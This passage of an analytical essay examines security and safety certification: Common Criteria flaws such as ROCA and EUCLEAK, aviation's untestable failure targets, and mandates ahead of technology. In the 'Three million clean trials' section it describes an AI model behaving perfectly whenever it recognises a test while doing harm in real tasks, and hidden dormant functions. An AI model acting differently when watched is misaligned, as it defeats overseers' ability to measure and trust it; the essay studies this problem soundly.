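### How a narrow target flatters a product

A small evaluation target is not misleading for a data diode, because the diode has only one job. For a more complicated product, the vendor can leave the difficult parts outside the evaluation boundary or assume that no attacker will reach them. Leaving out components lowers the cost of reaching a high assurance level, since the vendor has less to document and test.

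Janovsky and colleagues give the example of a network camera evaluated on the assumption that the local network was trustworthy. According to the certification report, attackers have "no chance to connect any malicious devices" to that network. The laboratory therefore probably never tested the network interface, where many buyers would expect an attack to begin.

An early EAL4 certificate for Windows was also based on an assumption about people, namely that users were well managed and had no hostile intentions. Microsoft (2005) later announced EAL4+ certificates for six Windows products and said the evaluation covered the broadest set of real-world scenarios of any operating system. Steve Lipner, who had cancelled Digital's kernel 15 years earlier, was one of the two Microsoft representatives who accepted the certificates.

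Buyers could find such limits by reading the security target. But the boundary of what was evaluated is often described informally and across several documents, so buyers may struggle to tell whether the product they use is the one the laboratory examined.

### Do higher levels mean fewer flaws?

The best statistical evidence comes from Janovsky and colleagues, who collected records of 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates. Their software matched the certified products to entries in the National Vulnerability Database, the American government's public list of security flaws. In a sample they checked by hand, 89 percent of the matches were correct.

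They then measured whether products with higher levels had fewer or milder flaws while their certificates were valid. On their scale, −1 means that higher levels always went with fewer or milder flaws, and 0 means no relationship. The result was −0.02 for the number of flaws, which is practically nothing, and −0.28 for their average severity. The relationship was slightly stronger for the specific requirement for attack testing, at −0.08 and −0.34.

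Flaws in higher-level products tended to be somewhat less serious, but hardly less common. This is weak support for the levels, and evaluation may not be the cause, since companies that pay for a high level may be more careful anyway. The data could also understate what evaluation achieves, because popular products attract more researchers and the matching counted flaws in parts of a product that the vendor had excluded from the evaluation target.

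The study leaves out smart cards, which hold most of the high-level certificates, because their makers rarely report flaws to the database. The database contained only two distinct smart card vulnerabilities, affecting 23 certificates, a low number that mainly reflects how the industry handles flaws.

About 41 percent of the vulnerabilities were public before the date of the certificate. Vendors may have fixed many of these in the certified version, but the published documents do not show which. The researchers also read 25 certificate updates that vendors had issued after a flaw became known. One changed only the manual, so that a vulnerable feature would stay switched off. Another, issued three years after certification, fixed three flaws that were already public when the product was certified. In several others, vendors dismissed a flaw as outside the target and gave their reasons in a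 document that the public cannot see.

### ROCA: keys that anyone could work out

RSA, a widely used method of encryption and digital signature, relies on two large secret prime numbers. The public key contains their product, and RSA is secure as long as nobody can work out the primes from it. In 2017 a group at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic found that a software library from the German chipmaker Infineon chose primes with a recognisable structure, which left an attacker far fewer possibilities to search.

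The ROCA attack needed only the public key, so a thief did not need physical access to the card. Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function* gives the researchers' estimates. Breaking a 1,024-bit key would take less than 45 days on one processor. A 2,048-bit key would take about 50 years, or a month on 600 processors, which is affordable for an attacker interested in one valuable key.

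*ROCA*, the discoverers' page at CRoCS, dates the flaw in products certified at EAL5+ to at least 2012, so it survived for about five years. Janovsky and colleagues, whose team includes two of the discoverers, link 16 certificates directly to the flaw. Another 119 certificates refer to those 16, but a reference does not always mean that one product contains the other.

The evaluations had included the library, and German chip certificates list the flawed version by number among the optional components. Because the laboratories' reports are confidential, outsiders cannot tell what the evaluators checked in the key generation or why they missed the problem. The formal parts of a high-level evaluation would probably not have helped, since a model of who may read which data has no rule against predictable primes.

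The chain of certificates was also a poor way to identify affected products. In June 2017 an Austrian provider sent EU member states a memo that named two of them. The Estonian government did not realise that its identity cards were affected until early September, shortly before municipal elections in which citizens could use the cards to vote online. Estonia's cards used a different certified chip with the same library, so following the references from the two named products would not have led to them.

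### EUCLEAK: a leak that lasted 14 years

Security keys such as the YubiKey, which people use to log in to websites, prove their identity with another signature method, ECDSA. For each signature the chip picks a fresh random number *k* and uses it to derive a number *r*. From these, the private key *d* and a digest *h* of the message, it computes

*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *rd*) mod *N*

where *N* is a fixed public number. The chip publishes *r* and *s*. Anyone who also learns *k* can rearrange the equation and calculate the private key:

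*d* = *r*⁻¹(*ks* − *h*) mod *N*

The chip must therefore keep *k* secret even while it computes *k*⁻¹. Infineon's software computed *k*⁻¹ with a long series of divisions whose duration depended on the numbers involved. Roche, a researcher at the French security company NinjaLab, placed a small probe near the chip, recorded its electromagnetic signals and used the differences in timing to recover *k*. Infineon had disguised *k* with a random mask, but the attack still worked.

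An attacker needs a few minutes with the opened device and about €10,000 of equipment. For many websites, the attacker also needs the victim's password. Roche took about a day to process the measurements, which yield a working copy of the security key for the targeted account. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes work at the security company NCC Group to reproduce the attack.

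The chip in the YubiKey 5 held an EAL6+ certificate. Roche estimates that the flaw had existed for more than 14 years, and that the affected chips and software went through about 80 evaluations between 2010 and 2024, plus almost 30 smaller certificate updates. Laboratories had applied the hardest attack tests on the Common Criteria scale to most of these products, and the second-hardest to the security chips used in computers.

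There is some basis for blaming the laboratories. Roche noticed early on that the operation took a different time on each run, which is surprising for such a sensitive step. Evaluators at this level have access to the source code, whereas Roche had to reconstruct the program from outside. In the laboratories' defense, Roche reports that nobody had published an attack of this kind on the division method and that at least one research paper had called the method safe.

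The eighty evaluations probably amounted to far fewer than eighty independent attempts. The laboratory that first evaluates a product usually carries out its later evaluations, and a vendor that reuses its software can also reuse much of the evidence. If evaluators all start from the same list of known attacks, the twentieth evaluation adds little to what the first one found.

After the discovery, heise online's *EUCLEAK* reported that some products certified by the BSI needed new certificates because they met the criteria only with updated software. Infineon's chips remained at the top levels. sec-certs' *Comparing certificates* includes a 2025 German certificate for one of them at EAL6+, valid until July 2030.

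### Do certified chips still resist better?

Defenders of the scheme can plausibly reply that a few famous flaws do not show that certification fails. Certified chips may still be much harder to break than uncertified ones, and the flaws that laboratories find before a product goes on sale rarely become public. However, there seems to be no published study comparing certified and uncertified chips.

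The indirect evidence is mostly favourable. Roche's project took two years, with long breaks, and nearly failed in 2023. Roche first attacked the signature's main calculation, an obvious target, and found nothing. The weakness was in a less prominent step near the end. The first attack might have broken an uncertified chip, although nobody has shown that it would. Roche also advises people to keep using affected security keys, because stealing a password online is much easier than borrowing and opening a device.

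The failure to catch ROCA is harder to defend. Exploiting it required no physical access, and anyone who knew the pattern could recognise a weak key from the public key alone. Nobody had thought of this test, though it was reliable and took little computation.

A third case suggests that certificates can be correct and still mislead. In 2019 researchers reported that a certified smart card, the Athena IDProtect, leaked its key through timing. The card used a certified software library that offered both secure and fast functions, and the library's security target stated that the fast ones lacked certain protections. The card's makers probably used the fast ones by mistake. The library's evaluation had described it accurately, but the card's evaluation missed the error.

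On this evidence, buyers can reasonably expect a chip with a high certificate to withstand attacks that specialists already know, but the certificate gives them little reason to assume that no serious flaw remains. How quickly the manufacturer can replace faulty software probably matters more to a buyer than the difference between EAL5 and EAL6.

### The American retreat

Critics complained almost from the start that Common Criteria evaluations cost too much for the confidence they gave. The encyclopedia entry *IEC 15408* records the related objection that evaluators mainly assess documents rather than the product itself. Operating systems were a particularly bad fit because they change quickly and are too large for anyone to examine completely.

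The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which runs the American scheme, moved to protection profiles that specify a narrow set of features and how the laboratory should test each one. NIAP's *Protection Profile for General Purpose Operating Systems* (2015) was a significant revision that took this approach. NIAP's *Collaborative Protection Profile for QQQQ* (2015), a template in which "QQQQ" stands for the type of product, comes with a separate document that defines the evaluation methods.

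For example, many operating systems load programs at unpredictable locations in memory, which makes some attacks harder. A profile can require the tester to start the same program on two identical computers and check that the locations differ. Two competent laboratories should get the same result, and the vendor can run the test before paying a laboratory.

The international agreement changed in the same direction. Since 2014, countries have recognised one another's certificates only up to EAL2, or up to EAL4 if the product follows a profile developed by an international technical group. The Common Criteria Portal instructs members to treat any other certificate at EAL3 or above as equivalent to EAL2 under the agreement, so Fox-IT's EAL7+ diode gets no extra recognition there for its formal proof.

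By 2024, the split between North American and European practice was nearly complete. jtsec found that all 73 US certificates issued that year used a protection profile and had no level, as did 31 of Canada's 33. France, the Netherlands and Germany issued all 49 certificates at EAL6, and the Netherlands issued the only one at EAL7.

The American approach largely prevents the criteria creep that vendors faced under the Orange Book. It also gives buyers a common minimum, because vendors can no longer write their own flattering security targets. For ordinary office products this looks like a worthwhile tradeoff, because the levels seem to indicate little about how many flaws a product has.

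But a vendor with a much better design now gets the same certificate as a competitor that just passes the tests. LOCK's developers had the same problem under the Orange Book. The American scheme has no level for a separation kernel like the one that reached EAL6+ in 2008. Buyers who need to keep secret and public networks apart have to look elsewhere for evidence that a product is secure.

Repeatable tests would not have caught ROCA either, since nobody could have put the pattern in a profile before 2017. It is less clear whether they would have caught EUCLEAK. A strict rule that sensitive calculations must always take the same time is easy to test, and Infineon's software would have failed it, so in this case the rule would have worked better than expert judgement. But it would also fail some products whose timing differences are harmless, which is why expert evaluators prefer to judge each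 case.

### Europe keeps the levels

The European Union has kept the levels and is replacing its national schemes with a single one, the EUCC. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, describes the scheme in *EUCC Certification Scheme* as voluntary and based on the framework that European countries already shared. It started on 27 February 2025. According to Thales' *Introducing EUCC*, France issued the first two certificates six weeks later, one for a Thales smart card used in vehicle tachographs.

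atsec's *One Year of EUCC*, by a company that both tests and certifies products, reports that the old national schemes in the EU have not been allowed to issue new certificates since the start of March 2026. Certificates are now appearing under the new scheme. sec-certs' *Common Criteria*, a public database, lists French ones from May and June 2026 at EAL4+ and EAL5+ for identity-document software.

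It is too early to say whether the change has improved anything. The abstract for ICCC's *2026 CC Statistics Report* (2026), a conference talk in September, called 2026 the first opportunity to assess the scheme's impact. The European Commission already wants to revise the law behind the scheme. Viou (2026) writes in *EUCC* that a January 2026 proposal is meant to speed up the adoption and maintenance of certification schemes and make it easier for companies to use certificates to show that they comply with other rules. The second change would give vendors a reason to seek a certificate besides persuading buyers that a product is secure.

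The EUCC has two grades of its own, "substantial" and "high", which depend on how strong an attacker the laboratory simulates. Attacker strength is more informative than the amount of design paperwork, which is consistent with the finding that attack testing predicts milder flaws slightly better than the overall assurance level does. But most of the products with the EUCLEAK flaw had already passed the hardest attack tests on the scale, so the new grades would not have singled them out.

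## What happens when a standard sets a target that no test can reach?

The laboratories that missed the EUCLEAK flaw could have found it with a better attack. But some standards set a target that even a perfect laboratory could not confirm, because a direct test would take hundreds of thousands of years. The best-known is in civil aviation, where a failure that could destroy an aircraft must occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Regulators kept that target, but for software they check how carefully the developer worked instead. Airliners have become very safe, yet nobody has measured whether a given flight-control program meets the target.

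### Half a million years of testing

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable". Its *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes such a failure as one that nobody expects during the operational life of all aircraft of one type, with an average probability of around 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) or less per flight hour.

To see how much testing this would take, suppose that a system fails at random at a constant rate of *λ* per hour. The chance that it runs for *T* hours without failing is e^(−*λT*). A clean run is convincing only if it would have been unlikely for a system that just missed the target. For a confidence level *C*, the chance of a clean run at rate *λ* should therefore be no more than 1 − *C*, which gives

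*T* = −ln(1 − *C*) / *λ*

To show with 99 percent confidence that a system's failure rate is at most one per billion hours, a tester needs about 4.6 billion hours without a failure (−ln(0.01) ≈ 4.6), or about 525,000 years on one unit. Ten thousand units running side by side would take more than 50 years.

The same formula works for systems that act only on demand, such as a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system, but the tester counts demands instead of hours.

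| Target | Clean evidence needed at 99% confidence | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 failure in 100,000 demands | 460,000 demands | About 320 days at one test a minute |
| 1 in 10 million demands | 46 million demands | About 88 years at one test a minute |
| 1 in a billion demands | 4.6 billion demands | About 8,800 years at one test a minute |
| 1 in a billion hours | 4.6 billion hours | About 525,000 years on one unit |

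*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, uses a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, a single system would run for more than a million years, on average, before failing. The paper adds that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that a test can rarely include more than ten of them.

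They also examined whether a tester could extrapolate from the bugs already found. In one experiment, a program failed on 98 percent of inputs before its first bug was fixed, and by the sixth bug it failed on less than 0.1 percent. If that trend continued, programmers would need to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years at the speed of a flight-control system.

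Faster computers have weakened part of this argument. If a thousand emulators each ran a program a thousand times faster than real time, they would get through 4.6 billion hours in about 190 days. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011) point out in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that more testing moves the doubt elsewhere. The tester now has to trust the simulated conditions and the program that decides whether each output is correct. An emulator that never produces a certain kind of sensor fault will not show how the software handles that fault, however long it runs.

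### Why three programs are not a thousand times safer than one

Engineers reach very low failure rates in hardware by combining parts that fail independently. A tempting software equivalent is to have three teams each write the same program and use the majority result.

Suppose each program gives a wrong answer on one input in a million. If their errors are independent, two or more will be wrong together on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input per second, the chance of a system failure in an hour is then about one in 100 million. If their errors are not independent, Butler and Finelli calculate that the chance could be as high as about one in 100.

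John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran an experiment in which 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, presumably because programmers find the same things difficult. Les Hatton later used the experiment's data to estimate that a vote among three versions would be five to nine times more reliable than one version. If failures had been independent, the average failure rate of 0.07 percent would have implied an improvement of several hundredfold.

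More testing can't easily justify the assumption that the versions fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A team that tested the system for 100 years would have a better than 90 percent chance of seeing no joint failure. If it then assumed independence, it would overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of more than 300.

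Voting is still useful, since even a fivefold improvement may be worthwhile. But it cannot replace the missing measurement, because someone would still have to show that the rate of joint failures is about as low as the target.

### What aviation checks instead

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988) explained how to show that aircraft systems were safe enough, but it exempted software from most of its methods because it was "not feasible to assess the number or kinds of software errors" left after testing. For software, it referred manufacturers to DO-178A, an industry committee's rules for software development. Its successors, DO-178B (1992) and DO-178C (2011), follow the same approach.

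A manufacturer first works out what would happen if a piece of software failed. Software whose failure could destroy the aircraft goes into the strictest of five levels, and software whose failure would have no effect on safety goes into the lowest. At stricter levels, the developer has to do more work and someone else has to check more of it. The developer has to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it.

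The developer must also show how much of the program the tests exercised, a measure called structural coverage. At the strictest level, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, a simplified rule might let an aircraft deploy its thrust reversers only if the left and right wheels are both carrying weight. Three tests are enough: both sides loaded, only the left, and only the right. Coverage is complete if the reversers deploy in the first test and stay closed in the other two.

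An assessor can check all this by confirming that the records exist and using a tool to measure the coverage. Aviation thus replaced a requirement that had no workable test with testable requirements for something different. Complete coverage of the reverser rule shows that the program follows the rule, but not how often the program will fail or whether the rule is a good one.

The FAA never relied on these rules alone. It also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely, so a critical function normally has a backup. Under the 2024 guidance, the numbers are guidelines, and calculation alone is generally not enough to show that a failure is extremely improbable. Europe's regulator went further in a draft document, telling manufacturers that careful development cannot be the only protection against losing all flight controls at once. *Software Reliability and the Misuse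 of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) notes that the regulator never formally issued the draft.

DO-178C states that a software level does not imply a failure rate. By contrast, the general industrial standard IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels, each with a range of failure rates and a set of recommended development practices, which invites people to assume that following the practices achieves the rate. Littlewood and Strigini found it astonishing that users of the standard still could not agree on what they could claim after following the practices.

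A target that nobody can test is also easy to tighten. The protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, needed a failure probability of one in 10 million demands. By 2011 the target for a proposed new British reactor was one in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini saw no matching progress in the ability to show that a system met such a target. If somebody had had to run the tests, the cost of testing would probably have been discussed before the target was tightened.

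### Does aviation's safety record confirm the number?

Daniels and Tudor think experience has shown that the development rules work. They report that in nearly 30 years of service, no passenger aircraft has been lost because software developed under DO-178B failed to implement its requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, agree that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to verify software against its requirements. They find this notable because the verification methods are quite elementary, mostly code reviews, automated analysis of the code, and testing.

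This is an impressive record. Daniels and Tudor give the world fleet as 27,012 commercial jets. If each flies 3,000 hours a year, the fleet accumulates about 81 million hours annually, or 2.4 billion over thirty years. The real total is lower because the fleet used to be smaller and many older aircraft had software from before DO-178B. With no losses in 2.4 billion hours, the formula would put the average rate below about 1.2 in a billion hours at 95 percent confidence, which is close to the target.

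But the record is an average over many different programs and versions, and a manufacturer needs to know about one new program before it flies. Even if every jet in the world ran the same program and nobody ever updated it, reaching 4.6 billion hours would take 57 years. The record also counts only lost aircraft, so the total stays at zero when a program fails but the pilots or a backup system recover. The record is therefore good evidence for the whole arrangement of rules, backups, trained crews and accident investigation, but it doesn't show how much the software rules contribute.

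It also leaves out accidents in which the software met its requirements. In 1993 an Airbus A320 ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw. One cause was a requirement, much like the reverser rule above, that delayed braking until both main landing gear legs registered the aircraft's weight. Tests with complete coverage would have confirmed that the software worked as specified.

In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, a sensor failed and the software met its requirements by pushing the nose down. A target for catastrophic failures per flight hour should count such cases, since passengers are no safer when the mistake is in the requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby trace all modern aircraft failures to the requirements stage, when engineers decide what the software should do and which hazards it has to handle.

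Specialists disagree about what to conclude. Daniels and Tudor reject most attempts to give software a failure rate, because software does not wear out and its failures aren't random in the way the formula assumes. They imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without a fault and then fail on 29 February 2020. Running a million copies for an hour each would not have revealed the problem either.

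Littlewood and Strigini accept that some confidence in software has to come from evidence other than testing, but they want engineers to state how much confidence, as a probability. Otherwise nobody can settle whether one set of practices is better than another. They complain that industry has used development rules for decades without collecting data on which ones work, such as how often a property that engineers have "proved" turns out to be false.

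Both pairs have a good case, and they agree on the main point, that no feasible test can generally confirm the billion-hour figure before a complex system enters service. Daniels and Tudor are right that a calculation based on false assumptions can be worse than none. (Tudor's company sells a formal verification tool, one of the alternatives they recommend.) But the complaint about missing data is hard to rebut. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that expensive analyses claiming the required tiny accident probabilities are often wrong, and does not attribute the errors to dishonesty. If the analysts are honest and still often wrong, recording which claims failed would be one of the few ways to improve.

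### A side-channel requirement waiting for its test

The American standard FIPS 140-3 covers cryptographic modules, the chips and programs that store keys and encrypt data for the government. It builds on an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, which has four security levels. Modules at the top two levels must resist "non-invasive" attacks, in which the attacker measures the module from outside, as in EUCLEAK.

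Unlike the billion-hour target, this requirement has a published test. ISO/IEC's *Testing methods for the mitigation of non-invasive attack classes against cryptographic modules* (2016) specifies how laboratories should check modules at Levels 3 and 4. They measure at the module's outer boundary. A final draft of the standard covers timing, power consumption and electromagnetic signals, and has a binding annex of pass and fail criteria.

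ISO/IEC 19790 lets a national validation authority replace the annex on test metrics, and NIST did so for the United States rather than simply adopting these criteria. Its replacement, *CMVP Approved Non-Invasive Attack Mitigation Test Metrics* (Schaffer, 2020), would therefore determine what a laboratory has to measure.

NIST appears to have started with an empty list. Because of this, vendors commonly marked non-invasive security as "not applicable" in the security policies they published in the first years of the scheme. A vendor that had built in protection could describe it under a separate heading for other attacks. NIST has since revised the companion documents on security policies, approved algorithms and key generation, and links each to a supplementary page. Its table shows no revision or supplementary page for the document on side channels.

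Leaving a requirement unenforced until a test exists has some advantages over enforcing it with a poor test. Laboratories don't have to certify resistance that they cannot judge, and vendors don't pay for documents that prove little. Fixed criteria for side channels are also hard to set, because a module might show no leak in 10,000 measurements but reveal its key to an attacker who takes a million.

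But the international standard associates Levels 3 and 4 with resistance to these attacks, so a buyer could easily assume that an American Level 3 certificate covers it. Vendors also get no extra credit for adding the protection, the same problem that LOCK's developers had. The arrangement makes most sense if somebody has a deadline for supplying the metrics, but NIST's publication page still listed the March 2020 document as current more than six years later.

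### Britain's requirement for proof

Britain's Ministry of Defence tried to specify the method instead of the failure rate. Its 1991 Interim Defence Standard 00-55 required formal methods for safety-critical software in military equipment. Contractors had to write a mathematical specification and show that the program met it, by either formal proof or a less detailed "rigorous argument". Many in industry objected that the tools were immature and that few engineers had the necessary training.

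The requirement was difficult, but at least one contractor met it. SHOLIS, a system that advises Royal Navy crews on when helicopters can safely operate from a ship, is believed to be the first project completed under the 1991 text. Its developers carried out about 150 proofs on the specification and dealt with about 9,000 statements that had to be proved about the code. They reported in 2000 that the specification proofs had found faults substantially more efficiently than any phase of testing.

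That result is encouraging because the proofs improved the product, and Lipner could not say the same of the documents that vendors wrote for Orange Book evaluators. But it is one project, described by the people who built it, and a contractor willing to go first was probably better at formal methods than most. It can't show whether the standard made British military equipment safer overall.

The ministry kept formal methods in a 1997 revision but gave up the mandate in 2004. Under a broader safety standard, 00-56, contractors then had to provide a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system was safe enough, but could choose their own methods. This let them use better techniques as they appeared, but assessors had to decide how much argument was enough, as they would have under a softer version of A2.

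### Three million clean trials

The testing formula also works for AI systems if the tester counts tasks. Suppose a standard requires 95 percent confidence that an AI agent commits harmful acts in fewer than one task in a million. Since −ln(0.05) is about 3, the tester needs about 3 million tasks with no harmful act.

That is within reach for short tasks on a computer and much easier than the aviation target, but it is also much weaker. An agent that handled 100 million tasks a day could meet it and still commit almost 100 harmful acts daily.

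The result is valid only if the trials are independent and representative of real use. Three million rewordings of a thousand tasks provide much less evidence than three million independent trials. Some real users will also try to make the agent misbehave, and they will keep trying until something works. If the developer updates the model, the count strictly speaking starts again, unless someone can show why the old results still apply.

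The tester also has to decide whether each of the 3 million outcomes was harmless, which in practice means using another program. If that program misses half of all harmful acts at random, the tester needs twice as many trials. But no number of trials will reveal a kind of harm that the program can't detect.

A more basic problem is that a model may behave differently when tested, and there is evidence that some models can recognise tests. A model might commit a harmful act in one of every thousand real tasks, a thousand times the permitted rate, but behave perfectly whenever it recognises a test. If it recognised every test, it would pass all 3 million trials, or even 3 billion. The formula would give a correct upper limit on how often the model misbehaves during tests, but that limit does not apply to real tasks.

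An imperfectly disguised test can still be useful. If the model recognises 99.9 percent of the trials as tests, it will treat the other 3,000 as real and commit about three harmful acts, giving the tester a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. If it recognises 99.99 percent, only 300 trials will seem real, and the tester will probably see no harmful acts. The conclusion therefore depends on how often the model recognises a test. The 3 million trials do not measure that rate, and the tester cannot correct for it without knowing it.

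Daniels and Tudor describe a similar problem in ordinary software. An attacker can hide a function that stays inactive until certain conditions occur, and the program may work normally for years before then. An engineer who suspects this can at least read the code, but nobody can yet read a large AI model's weights well enough to rule out a hidden function.

AI developers cannot simply copy aviation's solution of checking software against its requirements, because that depends on having a specification and understanding how the program works. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that foundation models, which developers build for many different uses, have no specification, and that nobody understands in detail how they work. Assessors can therefore only test the models from outside, including by trying to provoke failures, which Bloomfield and Rushby say gives "very low confidence".

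They recommend putting a simpler, well-understood component, called a guard, around the model to check what it does and block anything unsafe. This could make testing manageable in some cases. Even Daniels and Tudor accept that the statistics may be valid for a safety interlock with simple logic and no memory of earlier inputs. A guard that stops an agent from spending more than a fixed sum could be that simple. But a guard that must recognise harmful advice in ordinary language would probably need to be an AI model too, with its own 3 million trials.

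## When has a mandate ahead of the technology worked?

The best evidence for requiring a control before anyone can build it comes from limits on car exhaust. In 1970 the US Congress ordered cuts of about 90 percent in three pollutants, which no production car could then achieve. By 1981 carmakers had largely achieved two of the cuts and a weaker version of the third. Tailpipe emissions could be measured from the start. Two other rules for carmakers went less well. The crash protection rule had an inadequate test, and too few people were willing to buy electric cars, even though the rule requiring them had an excellent test.

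### Exhaust limits that no car could meet

Regulators had previously waited for the technology to exist before requiring it. According to the National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006), a lawyer for Los Angeles County advised in the 1950s that the county could not require emission controls until "a satisfactory device is perfected and available on the market". California followed much the same policy in the 1960s, which gave carmakers little reason to develop one. In 1969 the carmakers settled a lawsuit accusing them of colluding to keep clean technology off the market. The Orange Book's rule that a technique needed three worked examples could have the same weakness if the companies that had to comply were also expected to produce the examples.

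The Clean Air Act of 1970 set emissions limits before the technology to meet them existed. Carmakers had to cut hydrocarbons (unburnt fuel) and carbon monoxide by 90 percent from 1970 levels by 1975, and nitrogen oxides by 90 percent from 1971 levels by 1976. *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2007) gives the limits as 0.41, 3.4 and 0.4 grams per mile, respectively. Senator Edmund Muskie, the chief sponsor, accepted that industries would have to do "what seems to be impossible at the present time." Lee Iacocca of Ford predicted "irreparable damage to the American economy."

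The test for car emissions was mature before the technology to control them was. California had set up a standard driving schedule for measuring emissions in the 1960s. A laboratory could run a car through it and see whether it emitted 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide per mile or 34 grams, the 1970 level implied by a 90 percent cut. The law left the choice of technology to the carmakers.

The law also let the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suspend the limits for one year if carmakers could not meet them. To decide, the agency had to find out what was possible. Vinsel explains in *Establishing the State of the Art* that this was difficult because the 1969 settlement forbade carmakers from sharing their research on emission controls. The EPA held a series of hearings between 1972 and 1975.

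The agency at first refused a suspension, and the carmakers went to court. According to LexPlug's *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*, the judges ruled in 1973 that EPA had to show that its method of predicting what technology could achieve was reliable. EPA then set weaker interim limits for 1975. By July 1977 carmakers were preparing to build 1978 models they could not legally sell, so Congress postponed the hydrocarbon limit to 1980 and the other two to 1981. It also relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile.

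The interim limits still forced major changes to the cars. The National Research Council gives the share of new cars and light trucks that had each technology.

| Model year | No catalyst | Oxidising catalyst | Three-way catalyst, fuel injection or both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 100% | – | – |
| 1975 | 16.7% | 80.7% | 2.4% |
| 1980 | 0% | 94.4% | 4.6% |
| 1981 | 0% | 31.0% | 69.0% |

In an oxidising catalyst, the exhaust passes over small amounts of metals such as platinum, which help hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide burn. Lead in petrol makes the catalyst less effective, so regulators also had to get unleaded petrol into filling stations. A three-way catalyst removes nitrogen oxides as well, but only if the engine burns very close to 14.7 pounds of air for each pound of fuel. That required an oxygen sensor in the exhaust and a computer to adjust the fuel.

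By about 2000, new cars emitted at least 95 percent less of all three pollutants. Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s* puts the reduction since 1970 at 99 percent for cars now on the road.

### Did the rule cause the invention?

The rule almost certainly caused carmakers to install catalysts. The share of new vehicles with catalysts rose from zero to more than 80 percent in a single model year, and customers were not asking for them. Johnson's *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile* cites the president of the engineers' society, who wrote in 1970 that individual buyers would not choose to pay more for a cleaner car.

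It is harder to show that the rule caused the underlying inventions. Lee and colleagues collected 2,098 American patents on emission controls that companies applied for between 1970 and 1998. Applications rose sharply in the early 1970s and declined from the middle of the decade. They stayed below 50 a year until the late 1980s, while the limits did not change, and increased again around the time Congress tightened the law in 1990.

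The researchers then used the cost of the equipment that cars needed to comply as a measure of how strict the rules were, and compared it with patenting. The two were clearly linked in 1970–73 and 1990–93, among both carmakers and their suppliers, and the link was stronger in the earlier period. For 1978–81 they found a weak link in the opposite direction. They suggest that the industry had developed the three-way catalyst by the mid-1970s and thought it needed more time to perfect it.

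This evidence is good but not conclusive. The data begin in the year of the law, so they show little of what inventors were doing before it. In a companion paper in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007) used a simpler model that estimated one average effect for the whole period, and found no significant link for emission controls. They reasonably argue that the quiet 1980s diluted the average, but the result depends on how the model divides up the years. The paper also shows that patents on car safety rose and fell in much the same pattern. The researchers suspect that inventors in the car industry respond to the regulatory climate in general, though some other influence could have driven both patterns.

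Evidence from power stations supports the same conclusion. *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005) studied equipment for removing sulphur dioxide and found that regulation did more to induce invention than public research spending did. Even the expectation of regulation had an effect. By contrast, research grants paid for the class A1 proof tools before the rating existed.

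### A crash test without a proper dummy

In 1970 the federal agency that became NHTSA issued a rule requiring "passive" restraints, which protect people in a crash without them having to do anything. In practice this meant air bags. The agency had given up on persuading people to buckle up, because only 20 to 30 percent used lap belts and at most 5 percent used the combined lap and shoulder belt. The rule required every new car by August 1975 to keep the forces on test dummies below set limits in several kinds of crash, including hitting a wall at 30 mph.

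Several carmakers sued, and the case produced two rulings on standards for immature technology. In the Sixth Circuit's *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972), the companies argued that the agency could require only devices that were ready to install. The court disagreed, because carmakers could then block any improvement by declining to make it voluntarily, which was the situation Congress had wanted to end. The agency could therefore demand technology that did not exist yet, but it could not demand the impossible or put a manufacturer out of business. If the devices needed more work as the deadline approached, the court said, the agency should consider postponing, changing or abandoning the requirement.

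But the carmakers won their challenge to the test dummy. The court took the statute's demand for "objective terms" to mean that a test must give identical results under identical conditions, and that those results must be based on instrument readings rather than anyone's opinion. The dummy's specification allowed the neck to be stiff or floppy and the chest to absorb a blow in different ways, and it left the head's construction partly open. Two dummies could therefore both meet the specification and give different readings in the same crash.

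The agency had claimed only that the dummy was the best available, not that it was fully objective, and it promised a better specification later. Until then, it would not penalise a company whose car passed the company's own test but failed the agency's, as long as differences between the dummies explained the result. The court called this assurance "illusory", because officials would have to judge what had caused the difference. It held that carmakers can be made to invent a safety device, but cannot "simultaneously be required to develop a testing device" for it. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected that a faulty dummy was too minor a part of the rule to justify striking it down. The judges replied that the injury limits and test procedures were the main part of the rule.

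The court struck out the dummy specification and told the agency to delay requiring passive restraints until a reasonable time after it had issued a proper specification. Judge William Miller dissented in part. He thought "objective" meant only "measurable", and that the agency could set a measurable limit first and make the industry help develop the test. The majority's definition seemed too strict to him because it might also rule out checking by eye whether a dummy's arm had left the car in a rollover.

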